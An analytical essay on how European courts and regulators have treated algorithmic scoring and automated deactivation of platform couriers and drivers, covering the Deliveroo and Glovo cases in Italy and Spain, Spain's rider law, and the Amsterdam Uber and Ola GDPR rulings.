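Barbera relies on *CHEZ*, decided by the Court of Justice in 2015. An electricity company in Bulgaria had mounted its meters several metres up, out of customers' reach, in a mainly Roma district but not elsewhere. The court held that treatment is direct discrimination if ethnic origin determined the decision to impose it. Barbera reads this as making conscious intent unnecessary. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, also classes the Bologna case as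 direct discrimination on union grounds.

Pia De Petris, a labour law researcher, defends the judge's classification. In *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell'algoritmo di Glovo*, De Petris (2024) argues that software can discriminate directly if a programmer writes in a forbidden criterion or one inseparable from a protected characteristic. Missing a shift is separable from striking, because riders miss shifts for many other reasons. She doesn't think knowingly using a criterion with discriminatory effects is enough to make the discrimination direct.

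De Petris has the stronger argument on the evidence that Zompì had. The electricity company singled out a district where Roma lived, whereas Deliveroo treated strikers the same as riders who overslept. Strikers did fare worse than riders who had accidents, but so did riders who overslept, so striking does not explain the difference. Barbera's argument would be much stronger if the unions had proved their allegation that Deliveroo introduced priority booking in response to the first strikes. She also cites how quickly the company replaced the system, but companies drop contested practices for many reasons, including legal advice.

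The classification made no difference to the result, since Deliveroo failed to justify the rule. It would matter for a platform that brought data on no-shows and a serious argument about the cost of checking reasons. A judge would have to weigh that argument under Zompì's approach, but it would be irrelevant under Barbera's. De Petris doubts it would succeed. She accepts that organising work efficiently is a legitimate aim, but thinks the platform could have pursued it with software that distinguished protected absences from unjustified ones.

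### The appeal and the Palermo judgment

It is unclear whether Deliveroo appealed. The NIdiL CGIL handbook reports that it did, and that the Bologna Court of Appeal rejected the appeal on 14 December 2023 in judgment no. 658/2023. The union was a party to the case, so it should know, but two details don't fit. The handbook gives the appeal a register number from 2023, more than two years after Zompì's order. It also says the judges confirmed an order to cease the conduct, although Zompì had expressly ruled out such an order. Both details would fit the separate lawsuit over the UGL agreement, in which the same unions won a Bologna judgment in January 2023, so the entry may mix up the two cases. The appeal ruling needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

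The clearest successor to the Bologna ruling is the Palermo judgment of 17 November 2023. The Palermo branches of the same three CGIL unions brought the case, and the judge, Fabio Montalto, examined the "excellence score" used by Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company. Montalto did not cite the Bologna order by name, so we cannot say that he followed it, but he reached the same conclusion about strikes, and De Petris regards the two cases as mirror images.

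Glovo's score had four components: customer ratings, the number of deliveries in the last 28 days, work at high-demand times such as weekend dinners, and missed bookings, which Glovo called "no-shows". Couriers with higher scores could book slots first. Foodinho said that no-shows made up only 5% of the score and that few slots filled up. Montalto answered that a disadvantage counts even if it is rare, and that choosing one's hours before others do is a benefit in itself.

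Like Deliveroo, Foodinho argued that nobody had pointed to an actual victim. Montalto accepted that a claimant needs a concrete interest in the case, but held that a real potential for discrimination provides that interest when the affected workers cannot be identified. Foodinho also suggested that strikers could check in and refuse orders. Montalto compared this to an employee who comes to work and then refuses to do any. That is a lawful way to strike, but so is staying at home, and a company may not choose between them for its workers.

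Montalto went further than Zompì on one point. She had objected that riders could not justify an absence with proven reasons. He wrote that even letting riders declare the reason for an absence would not remove the discrimination, because announcing a strike individually is only one way of striking. This is difficult to put into practice, since, as he acknowledged, an undeclared strike may be impossible to notice when couriers are free to work or not. A platform that wants to respect both rulings could perhaps stop counting absences in a city on a day for which a union has called a strike, so that couriers would not have to declare anything.

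Montalto also considered criteria other than absences. Counting deliveries and weekend dinners disadvantaged couriers whose age, disability or family responsibilities limited when and how much they could work, and the weekend criterion disadvantaged Jewish couriers who observe the Sabbath. Foodinho did not know its couriers' personal circumstances, and Montalto remarked that it did not seem interested in knowing them. He found that this indifference, in a system that made couriers compete for shifts, amounted to indirect discrimination. As in Bologna, the company had offered no real business justification and claimed only that the score protected other couriers.

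Foodinho was still using its score, so Montalto could issue orders that Zompì could not. He told the company to stop the discrimination and, after consulting the unions, to adopt a plan to remove its effects. He also awarded the unions €40,000 but refused their request for a daily fine for delay, reasoning that complying would mean substantially rethinking how the company organised its work.

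## Spain's Glovo judgment and rider law, from 2020

Glovo's couriers in Spain could justify an absence, which Deliveroo's riders in Italy could not. A courier who missed a booked slot lost 0.3 points from a score with a maximum of five, unless they showed a justified cause. Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, described this system in a judgment of 25 September 2020, three months before the Bologna order. The court had to decide whether a courier was an employee, and it treated the score as evidence that he was. It did not rule on whether Glovo had treated his illness fairly.

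### The score and a courier with flu

The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 805/2020* (2020) repeats the Madrid trial court's findings of fact. The courier appears as Desiderio, probably not his real name. He joined Glovo in September 2015 as a self-employed worker. In 2016 he told the company that it provided more than 75% of his income, and they signed a contract under a Spanish category for self-employed people who depend on one client. He delivered on his own motorcycle and earned €18,184 in the year to October 2017. For a simple delivery the customer paid €2.75, of which he got €2.50.

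Desiderio booked time slots, set his phone to "available" and waited for orders, which Glovo's software could assign to minimize total costs. He could refuse an order even after accepting it. He did so eight times between July and October 2017, and his score did not fall.

Glovo called its courier score "fidelity" until July 2017 and "excellence" after that. Both versions combined customers' ratings, efficiency in the most recent orders and work at peak times ("diamond hours"). The judgment does not give the weight of each factor. Couriers with higher scores had priority for incoming orders, and the score affected which time slots they could choose.

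Glovo also deducted 0.3 points from a courier's score for each booked slot he missed, unless he reported and justified the cause through a set procedure. Two unexcused absences would take a courier from 4.8 to 4.2. The judgment contains almost nothing else about this procedure. It does not list the causes that Glovo accepted, describe the proof a courier had to send, or identify who at the company decided. The trial court relied mainly on two documents from the courier and a report by Glovo's own expert, who confirmed it at the hearing. This is decent evidence that the procedure existed, but it does not show that the procedure worked.

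Desiderio's record is the only test of the scoring system in the judgment, and the results are odd. On 19 October 2017 he emailed Glovo that he had a fever and asked the company to take away that day's slots, and Glovo replied "Done!" He sent similar messages on the next two days and got similar answers. His score was 4.8 on 18 October and 1 on 21 October. By 24 October, when he was back at work and delivered nine orders, it was 4.2, and the next day it was 5.

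The court did not explain the drop. If penalties alone caused it, Desiderio would have had to miss about 13 slots. That is possible over three days, but Glovo had told him it had removed the penalties. Perhaps staff cancelled them only later, or perhaps he had not sent the proof that the procedure required. The score may also have fallen because he had delivered nothing for three days. In that case the procedure had a gap, since it could cancel the penalty for an absence but could not credit a sick courier with the diamond hours he would otherwise have worked. Deliveroo's index for participation at peak times would have hurt a sick rider in the same way.

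Desiderio fell ill again and asked Glovo on 27 October to remove his slots. Four days later the company apologised for not dealing with the request in time. He made no deliveries from November to February. In December he sued, arguing that Glovo had tacitly dismissed him for being ill, and claimed €10,000 for health discrimination. In March 2018 Glovo wrote that it was ending the collaboration at his own wish. He replied that he had given no notice and that what Glovo called collaboration was "pure and simple work".

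### The score as evidence of employment

Two Madrid courts rejected his claims and found that he was self-employed. The Supreme Court took the case because the regional high court, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Asturias, had found another Glovo courier to be an employee in *Sentencia 1818/2019* (2019).

In Spanish law an employee works for pay, on someone else's account and within that person's organisation and direction. The actual working relationship counts for more than the contract's label, and in doubtful cases judges weigh the signs for and against employment. The Madrid high court had listed nine signs of self-employment. One was that Desiderio chose his own hours, although the court acknowledged that he could lose points for being unavailable. Another was that he had to announce his absences but not justify them. These findings are consistent if a courier could either give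 no reason and accept the penalty, or give his reason and try to avoid it.

The Supreme Court accepted that some facts pointed away from employment. Desiderio could refuse orders, choose his slots and work for other platforms, and he was liable to customers for damaged goods. But it thought the score undermined his freedom to choose his hours. A courier who was unavailable at the busiest times got a lower score, and therefore fewer orders and less income, which the judges considered equivalent to losing work and pay. They added that Glovo stopped assigning orders to couriers who missed booked slots, unless they had reported and proved a justified cause. Glovo did not need a fixed rota, because couriers competed for the best hours and there were enough couriers for someone to take any slot a colleague declined.

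The score was important evidence, but there was much more. Glovo tracked couriers by GPS and told them how to address customers. It set every price and drew up the invoices that couriers formally sent to it. Its contract listed thirteen breaches for which it could end the relationship, some copied almost word for word from the legal grounds for disciplinary dismissal. The judges also treated customer ratings as a form of supervision, comparing them to the inspectors a company had used, and the complaints it had collected about its workers, in an earlier case.

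The Supreme Court's full labour chamber unanimously declared that Desiderio was an employee, but he still lost his dismissal claims. To reopen them there, he had to cite a conflicting judgment from another court on that point, and he had not. The Supreme Court therefore left the rejection in place without examining whether Glovo had penalised him for being ill.

### Whether asking for reasons makes a platform an employer

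The case seems to put platforms in a dilemma. A company that asks a courier why he stayed away, and wants proof, acts like an employer, and the Madrid high court's list suggests that not asking can make it look less like one. But a company that refuses to ask may discriminate. The Bologna court found that Deliveroo had done so, despite its argument that ignoring reasons suited independent businesses.

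The claim that asking workers for their reasons makes a company their employer is weaker than it seems. The Supreme Court treated the penalty and the priority for high scorers as signs of control, and mentioned the justified-cause procedure only as an exception to the penalty. If Glovo had abolished the procedure and kept the penalty, couriers would have had less freedom to miss a slot, and the case for employment would have been at least as strong. Businesses also ask for reasons from suppliers they don't employ. Commercial contracts often excuse a supplier who could not deliver because of an accident or a flood, but the supplier normally has to show what happened.

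Refusing to ask workers for their reasons does not reliably protect a company. In the 2020 Glovo judgment, the Supreme Court cited its 1986 ruling on motorcycle messengers, who had to phone their company before ten each morning to get the day's jobs and faced a penalty if they called late. They did not come to work every day, which might have suggested independence. The court held in 1986 that this was merely a result of how the company had set up the contract to avoid employing them. It added that the company's conduct made it impossible to know the causes of the absences, which in a proper employment contract could have been leave, holidays or illness. The court therefore refused to count not knowing those causes in the company's favour.

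Discrimination law weakens the dilemma further because it also protects the self-employed, as the Bologna case showed. A platform that penalises couriers for not working must therefore take protected reasons for absence into account, whether or not the couriers are employees.

Part of the dilemma remains in close cases. Judges weigh many signs together, so a demand for doctor's notes could decide the question in favour of employment, and a platform might face labour law claims partly because it had complied with discrimination law. It would be sensible for courts not to count an exception that discrimination law requires as a sign of employment. The Supreme Court did not have to consider this, because the other evidence against Glovo was strong.

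A platform can also avoid the problem by not penalising absences. It then doesn't need to know why anyone stayed away, and couriers have more of the freedom that the company says they have. Saturday evenings become harder to staff, and the platform may have to pay more for them, as businesses usually do when they want independent suppliers to work at inconvenient times. The platforms wanted the attendance of employees without the cost of employing them, which is much harder to defend than it looks when framed as a dilemma.

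### The rider law

The Spanish government began talks on delivery platforms with the main unions and employers' associations in October 2020, a month after the judgment, and they reached an agreement on 10 March 2021. The government put it into law through an emergency decree of 11 May, *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021*, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2021). The decree took effect three months after publication, on 12 August. Parliament then replaced it with Law 12/2021 of 28 September, whose two substantive provisions are identical to the decree's (BOE, 2021). Both provisions amend the Workers' Statute, Spain's main labour law.

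One provision of the decree creates a presumption of employment for people who do paid delivery work for a company that organises, directs and controls the work through a digital platform. The control may be "direct, indirect or implicit" and may operate through algorithmic management of the service or of working conditions. According to the decree's preamble, indirect control includes cases in which a worker's freedom is only apparent, because using it has consequences for keeping the job, the amount of work or other conditions. The Supreme Court made essentially the same argument about the excellence score.

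The provision applies the Statute's general presumption of employment, which a company can rebut with evidence. Couriers must still show that the platform controls their work, and a company can dispute that too. The provision covers only delivery, so it excludes ride-hailing drivers and cleaners who find work through an app.

For delivery platforms, the presumption removes most of what was left of the dilemma. A score that lowers a courier's access to work is a form of algorithmic control whether or not the company asks about reasons. A platform that keeps such a score gains little by staying ignorant, because the score itself brings it within the presumption. (The EU adopted its own presumption of employment for platform workers in 2024.)

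The other provision, Article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute, gives information rights to the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. The company must tell the council the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or artificial intelligence systems, including those used for profiling, that affect decisions about working conditions or about getting and keeping a job. The right is not limited to platforms, so a works council in a bank or a warehouse has it too. It is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one way, because it covers software that influences a decision even if a human makes it.

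### What a works council would learn

If Article 64.4(d) had applied in 2017 and Glovo's couriers had had a works council, the company would have had to tell the council that the score combined ratings, efficiency and diamond hours, that a missed slot took 0.3 points off the score, and that a justified cause cancelled the penalty. It would presumably also have had to disclose which causes it accepted, since the article covers rules. It is less clear whether the article's term "parameters" includes the exact weight of each factor. The preamble calls for the greatest respect for trade secrets but adds that information about the effects of algorithms on work does not threaten them, so a company and a council could each cite it in support of its position.

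The works council would have known much more than Desiderio did, but it could not have told him why his own score fell from 4.8 to 1. The rider law gives the council a right to know how the system works in general. It does not entitle a courier to an explanation of a particular result, for which he would have to rely on the GDPR.

Article 64.4(d) does not give a courier a hearing or require the company to consider the courier's reasons. Deliveroo could have complied fully by telling a works council that it counted every missed session against the rider, with two narrow exceptions. The council could then object, but its right to be informed does not allow it to veto the system or require changes.

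Even so, the information could matter a lot in court. The Bologna unions had to sue without knowing Deliveroo's formula. A works council that had the rules in writing could use them to show a judge that the company treats a strike like any other absence. The law would then help couriers whose reasons a company ignored, but only if someone also brought a discrimination claim.

The preamble acknowledges that the presumption will work only if there is verifiable information about how platforms organise the work. But the law gives that information to employees' representatives, and couriers had no works council to receive it as long as their platform treated them as self-employed. Labour inspectors could partly make up for this, and according to the preamble, their work lay behind many of the court rulings on delivery platforms.

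### Fines, hiring and a criminal case

Glovo kept using freelance couriers after the rider law took effect, under a new model that it introduced in 2021 and kept for more than three years, according to WageIndicator's *Glovo decides to move to employment based model for delivery riders* (2024). Spain fined the company €79 million in 2022, mainly for unpaid social security contributions from 2018 to 2021, and another €56.7 million in January 2023, according to ESM Magazine's *Delivery Hero faces €100m earnings hit as it hires Spanish riders*. Most of the period covered by the larger fine was before the rider law, so that fine depended largely on the older rules about who counts as an employee.

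On 2 December 2024 Delivery Hero, Glovo's German parent company, announced that Glovo would move to employment contracts in Spain. Delivery Hero said it wanted to avoid further legal uncertainty, and it expected the change to reduce its earnings by about €100 million in 2025. That is more than the fine for roughly four years of not employing couriers. The comparison is crude, because the business had changed and Glovo also faced claims for contributions and VAT, but it suggests why the fines alone did not change the company's mind. Delivery Hero also raised its estimate of what it might owe for past years from €330–550 million to €440–770 million.

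Glovo's founder, Óscar Pierre, also faced a criminal case about falsely self-employed couriers. In July 2026 his lawyers asked a court to close it and accused the labour inspectorate of possible ulterior motives (Público, *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa*, 2026). In early September prosecutors asked for him to stand trial for an offence against workers' rights (Solé Altimira, *La Fiscalía pide llevar a juicio al fundador de Glovo*, 2026). Later that month the judge moved the case to the last step before a trial, reasoning that Glovo had kept the same relationship with its couriers despite rulings requiring it to hire them (Público, *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo*, 2026).

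Courts were also still ruling on the old freelance model. *CCOO celebra la decisión judicial del TSJMU* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the union federation CCOO welcomed a ruling by Murcia's high court that 140 Glovo couriers belonged in the social security system as employees. This was almost six years after the Supreme Court's judgment, which shows how slowly a ruling about one courier reaches others when the company keeps litigating.

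On the rider law's fifth anniversary, Olías (2026) concluded in *Cronología de cinco años de la 'Ley Rider'* that the law had notably limited abuses, after years of fines and threats of prison for executives. That seems fair for employment status. The government also wants to extend the law to all digital platforms, including those for domestic work. The labour ministry opened a consultation on this in August 2026, and Spain had until 2 December to comply with the EU directive (RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026)).

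Conflicts have continued since couriers became employees, though some now resemble ordinary labour disputes. Glovo workers in Vigo called a strike for two consecutive weekends in October and November 2026 for better pay and conditions, according to El Español's *Huelga de los trabajadores de Glovo en Vigo para reclamar mejoras laborales* (2026). Under the excellence score, a courier who had booked those evenings and joined the strike would have lost 0.3 points for each slot, unless Glovo accepted a strike as a justified cause. It is unclear from the Supreme Court's judgment whether it did.

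### Works councils and algorithms in practice

There is far less public evidence about the right to information than about the presumption of employment. The fines and court cases concerned contracts and contributions, and do not show whether any works council at a delivery platform has obtained the parameters of a score or got one changed.

In October 2026 CCOO and UGT, Spain's two largest unions, agreed improvements for more than 8,000 couriers at Uber Eats. CCOO says the deal sets up a permanent dialogue with the company on jobs, pay, working hours and algorithmic management. This could be more useful than Article 64.4(d) by itself, because the unions can discuss a rule with the company as well as learn about it. But the dialogue is only a promise to talk, and El Español's *CCOO y UGT acuerdan mejoras laborales para más de 8.000 'riders'* (2026) reports that the unions were still calling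 for urgent negotiations on a full collective agreement.

The dialogue at Uber Eats will also cover disputes over workplace elections, which matter here because the right to information is of little use without an independent council to exercise it. The Basque union ELA alleges that a subcontractor that delivers for both Glovo and Uber Eats favoured a friendly union in the election of workers' representatives, according to El Salto's *ELA denuncia presiones en una flota externa de Glovo y Uber Eats* (2026). Workers described threats, and offers of protective equipment if they agreed not to stand for ELA. An arbitrator sided with ELA, which wants the election annulled.

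Subcontracting also creates a legal problem. Article 64.4(d) requires "the company" to inform the works council, and for these couriers "the company" most naturally means the subcontractor that employs them. If Glovo or Uber Eats runs the software that assigns and evaluates their work, the subcontractor may not know its parameters either.

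## Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts, from 2021

Uber and Ola drivers went to court in Amsterdam to test how far the GDPR entitles individual workers to an explanation, which Spain's rider law does not give them. Most of the drivers worked in Britain. They sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there, and they sued Ola through its Dutch company. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers access their data.

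The courts ruled on access to data, explanation and human review. They did not decide whether any driver had a good reason for the conduct the software flagged.

### The first rulings, February and March 2021

On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had made solely automated decisions when it accused a group of drivers of fraud and closed their accounts (ruling quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog, a Leiden University weblog, 2022). The court annulled the decisions, gave Uber a week to reopen the accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

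This was a default judgment, given because Uber had not appeared to defend itself. In such cases a Dutch court normally grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so the ruling is weak evidence of how Uber's system worked. It came before the three rulings in March, but the blog dates it to 14 April, which makes it look as if the court had changed its mind.

On 11 March the same court decided the three contested cases. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software only raised a signal, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its employees had to agree before anyone lost an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, did not apply. According to WageIndicator's short case summary, *March 2021*, Uber had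 never specified what two of the four drivers were supposed to have done. The court ordered Uber to give those two the personal data behind the decision so that they could check it.

In the second Uber case, the drivers asked about automated decisions such as matching drivers with passengers. The court thought these had some influence on drivers but not a significant one, and dismissed the claim, as the law firm De Clercq explains.

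Ola did worse in court than Uber. Its software made deductions from drivers' earnings, and the court found that no human took part in those decisions. The company therefore had to explain the logic behind them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), two legal scholars at Radboud University, write that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. Ola also had to give drivers access to anonymised passenger ratings and to the data behind two profiles it kept on them, but it could withhold much else they had asked for. An earlier post on the UK Human Rights Blog describes the ruling as an order to be more transparent, while Eurofound stresses that Ola did not need to disclose further data.

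The drivers' side complained that workers now had to show that a decision was automated before they could ask how it was made, according to a news report that DP Tribune reposted. The complaint is fair because only the company knows who or what closed an account, so a driver may need the company's records to prove a right to see them. Discrimination law had put the burden of proof on Deliveroo in Bologna ten weeks earlier, and the GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply.

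### Why the appeal court called the review symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, 796 and 804). Judgment 796 concerned the four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. The court heard much the same description of Uber's procedure as the District Court had, but reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers.

Uber said that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and that two employees of its operational risk team in Kraków made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output, according to *Uber judgment*, a case note by the law firm BDK Advokati.

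Uber described a procedure but didn't explain how its employees had influenced these particular decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*, reports that the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the team had settled by talking to them after a temporary block. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the manual investigations to be much more than a symbolic act.

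Uber's own privacy notice did not help its case, because during the period the court examined, it gave deactivating users caught in fraud as an example of automated decision-making.

The standard comes from guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities, which require that the person who intervenes have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the intervention not be merely symbolic. Two employees with the power to clear a driver meet the first requirement on paper. Fairly simple evidence could have shown that Uber met the second. Suppose the team had reviewed 500 flags in a month, phoned 200 drivers and reopened 60 accounts. Those figures would show that review sometimes changed the outcome. If the team had reopened none, the software might have been extremely accurate, or the employees might have approved whatever it suggested, and the court would have had to look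 at individual files to find out which. Uber offered neither figures nor files that persuaded the judges.

The remaining driver lost because the court thought Uber's interview with the driver before closing the account made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is imperfect evidence that an employee considered a driver's case fairly. An employee can hold one after making up her mind, while another can clear a driver from the location data without phoning him. The court used the interview to establish that a person had taken part, and did not judge whether the driver's account was a good one. Its approach still helps drivers with a good reason, because an employee who never speaks to a driver will seldom learn that the passenger asked for a detour or never came to the car.

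### A right to an explanation, but a narrow one

The finding about human review also determined which drivers could get an explanation. Article 15 requires companies to disclose automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)" and, "at least in those cases", to give meaningful information about its logic. The appeal court held that this covers only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It relied on the English and French versions and on the regulators' guidelines, though it acknowledged that the Dutch text, read literally, could also cover decisions involving a human.

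In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), Metikoš, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, is not convinced by the court's position. The words "at least in those cases" can refer back to automated decision-making in general, in English and French as well as in Dutch, and the guidelines do not exclude a wider right. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš still finds the court's position understandable because the provision is so unclear.

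Under the narrow view, a company can take its decision outside Article 22 by interviewing the driver, and so escape the duty to explain the software that started the process. This mattered less for the driver who lost the appeal, because Uber's message had described the behaviour that led to the closure. It would matter a lot for Jonas, the imaginary courier whose story an employee checked before the company sent him one line about a breach of its terms. He could ask for his personal data but would have no right to learn how the software had singled him out. Metikoš has the better argument, because a person may depend heavily on software even when an employee takes the final decision.

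The court was more generous about which systems count. In judgment 793, the drivers asked about Uber's matching of passengers with drivers, its pricing and its calculation of average ratings. Judgment 804 covered Ola's fraud probability score, its "earnings profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides. According to WageIndicator, the court found that Uber and Ola had wrongly refused the requests for information, although it rejected one Uber driver's request.

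Uber's matching system shows why drivers would want an explanation even when nobody accuses them of anything. Uber calls it "batched matching", which generally means that software collects requests for a short time and assigns them together. Suppose one driver is two minutes from a first passenger and three minutes from a second, while another driver is three minutes from the first passenger and nine from the second. If the software sent the first passenger the nearest car, the two passengers would wait 11 minutes in total, but swapping the cars reduces that to six. The first driver sees only that the app didn't assign them the closest passenger. The American driver who refused a distant request in 2015 because other cars seemed closer may have been matched this way, though Uber may have used a different method then.

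The same software assigns every offer a driver gets, so although each offer matters little by itself, over a year the software has a large influence on what that driver earns. The District Court had not found a significant effect. The appeal court's view was more realistic, and it means that companies can't avoid the law by splitting one important decision into thousands of small ones.

The Court of Appeal also settled, for these cases, what an explanation must contain. Companies had to name the factors used in a decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", and tell drivers enough to understand the decision or challenge it. An aggregate weight could mean, for instance, telling a driver that recent cancellations count more than ratings, without publishing the formula. The court required more than some scholars, including Sandra Wachter and her co-authors in 2017, who had argued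 that Article 15 only requires a general description of how a system works, which a company could give before making any decision.

Uber and Ola had supplied some data as PDF files, which the court did not accept as "structured, common, and machine-readable". A driver who wants to add up two years of fares needs a table that a computer can process.

### Trade secrets

Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would help cheats get round them and competitors copy them. The court held that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others limits the right to a copy of personal data, not the right to information about automated decisions, as BDK Advokati explains. Dutch law allows a company to refuse an access request where necessary and proportionate to protect others. But Uber and Ola had refused everything, and the court thought they could protect their secrets while still giving partial information.

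The court therefore left room to keep some details secret, but did not say exactly which ones. Uber and the drivers were back in court six months later.

### The cancellation-fee rule

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court considered whether Uber had obeyed the appeal ruling in the cases of three drivers. TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) reports that Uber had complied for one but not the other two.

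The two drivers who won had received no information about the automated flags that started their cases. Uber had sent them more information about the review by its employees, a review the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, rejected this argument. She also suggested that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business and revenue model, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. This was a suspicion, not a finding, and ADCU had an interest in publicising it.

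By then Uber owed €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The money was due to the drivers, not the state, though Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) and others called it a fine. Dutch courts attach such payments to an order to give the party a financial reason to comply. Dudok van Heel refused to cap Uber's payments because it had not yet complied.

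Uber did tell the third driver what rule it had applied. It said its software looked at how many cancelled rides had earned him a cancellation fee, how many rides he had performed, and the ratio between the two in a given period. He had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short time, so the software flagged possible cancellation-fee fraud. The judge found this explanation clear and, for the time being, sufficient.

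The driver disagreed because he still did not know at what ratio Uber would treat someone as a suspected fraudster. Uber replied that publishing the ratio would make "fraud with impunity to just below that ratio childishly easy", and the judge accepted this.

An Uber spokesperson told TechCrunch that the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the review, as was standard practice. This is only partly consistent with the appeal ruling, because employees had been involved but Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic.

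### Two drivers with the same numbers

A cancellation fee pays a driver for time wasted on a passenger who cancels late or doesn't turn up. A dishonest driver can exploit it by making sure the passenger never finds the car.

Suppose two drivers, Amina and Ruben, each accept 40 bookings in a week, complete 28 rides and collect 12 cancellation fees. Most of Amina's bookings are late at night outside a concert hall, where passengers order several cars at once and take the first that comes. Twelve of her passengers never appear. Ruben parks round the corner from 12 of his passengers, ignores their calls until he can claim the fee, and cancels.

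The rule that Uber disclosed uses three quantities, which are the same for both drivers: 12 cancelled rides with a fee, 28 performed rides and a ratio of 0.43. Software that uses only these numbers must treat Amina and Ruben alike, flagging both if the secret limit is below 0.43 and neither if it is above. No limit would separate them, since they differ only in why the rides were cancelled. Austin noticed that people with a good excuse often object to a plain statement of what they did, and Amina could likewise object to a record that she cancelled 12 rides.

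This example partly supports the judge's decision on secrecy, because publishing the limit would mainly help the dishonest driver. If the limit were 0.40 and Uber published it, Ruben could stay under it by stopping at 11 fees, since 11 divided by 29 is 0.38. Amina could not do the same, because she has no control over how many passengers fail to turn up.

Disclosing the limit would still have one benefit for an honest driver. If the limit were 0.50, the software should never have flagged Amina, and she could not discover the mistake without knowing the limit. A court or regulator could check this in confidence, which seems better than publishing the number or trusting the company.

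The rule is defensible as a first filter, because a driver with 12 cancellation fees in 40 bookings is more likely to be cheating than a driver with one. But even a good filter flags many honest people when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drivers avoid passengers on purpose, and the rule flags 15 of them. Suppose it also flags 1% of the other 980, who were just unlucky. The rule has then flagged about 25 drivers, 10 of them honest. Closing all 25 accounts would be wrong in four cases out of ten, so what happens after a driver is flagged matters a good deal.

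A person could tell Amina and Ruben apart without much difficulty. They could check the location data to see whether the car had reached the pick-up point, check the call log to see who had phoned whom, and ask the passengers what had happened. They could also ask Amina, and easily check her answer about the concert hall against the time and place of the bookings.

The explanation helps her because she can use the three quantities to identify those 12 bookings and look for messages or witnesses. The word "fraud" alone gives her nothing to answer. But she also needs somebody at Uber who will read her reply and can reopen the account. The October ruling did not give the third driver that, and it left open whether Uber had been right to treat him or the other two as fraudsters. The Amsterdam cases enforced the right to information that a driver would need to contest a decision, but none reached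 the point where a judge had to decide whether a driver's reason cleared him.

### The regulator's fine in 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000, a much larger penalty than the courts had imposed, for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for not informing drivers properly about them. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had complained in France in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains.

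The judgments on closed accounts had mainly concerned what Uber's employees did after a fraud flag. The Dutch regulator also examined the block that software imposed immediately. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when Uber suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and trips that drivers had supposedly accepted without meaning to complete, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

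These signals have the same weakness as the cancellation-fee rule. A driver who goes round a closed street covers the same extra distance as one who is padding the fare. Passengers also mark drivers down for traffic jams, as Lee and colleagues heard in 2015, and the average rating doesn't show why. The regulator objected that nobody at Uber had looked at the cases before drivers lost their income. It did not need to consider whether any particular detour was justified.

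Uber denies part of this and is appealing. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently close such accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the regulator's finding on low ratings, so the appeal will have to settle a question of fact. The finding on temporary suspensions looks firmer, since Uber's main public defence is that they were short. Even a few days without income can be serious for a full-time driver.

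Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which works out to about €6.5 million per driver. That count covers one year out of about five and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine is roughly 46% of the legal maximum. The total number of affected drivers would be a much better guide to whether the fine is proportionate, but the regulator has not published one.

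### Employment status and the dispute over pay

The GDPR became more important to Dutch drivers when a broad claim to employment failed. In September 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's drivers were employees. Eurofound reports that the court described algorithmic management as a "modern relationship of authority", which is close to what Spain's Supreme Court had written about Glovo's score. On 27 January 2026 the Court of Appeal declined to treat all drivers as employees. Their status varies from case to case, and a driver who really behaves as an independent business, for example by making his own investments, can be self-employed (WageIndicator's *Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context*). The Court of Appeal's ruling followed a 2025 Dutch Supreme Court decision under which two drivers who do identical work can differ in status (Mondaq).

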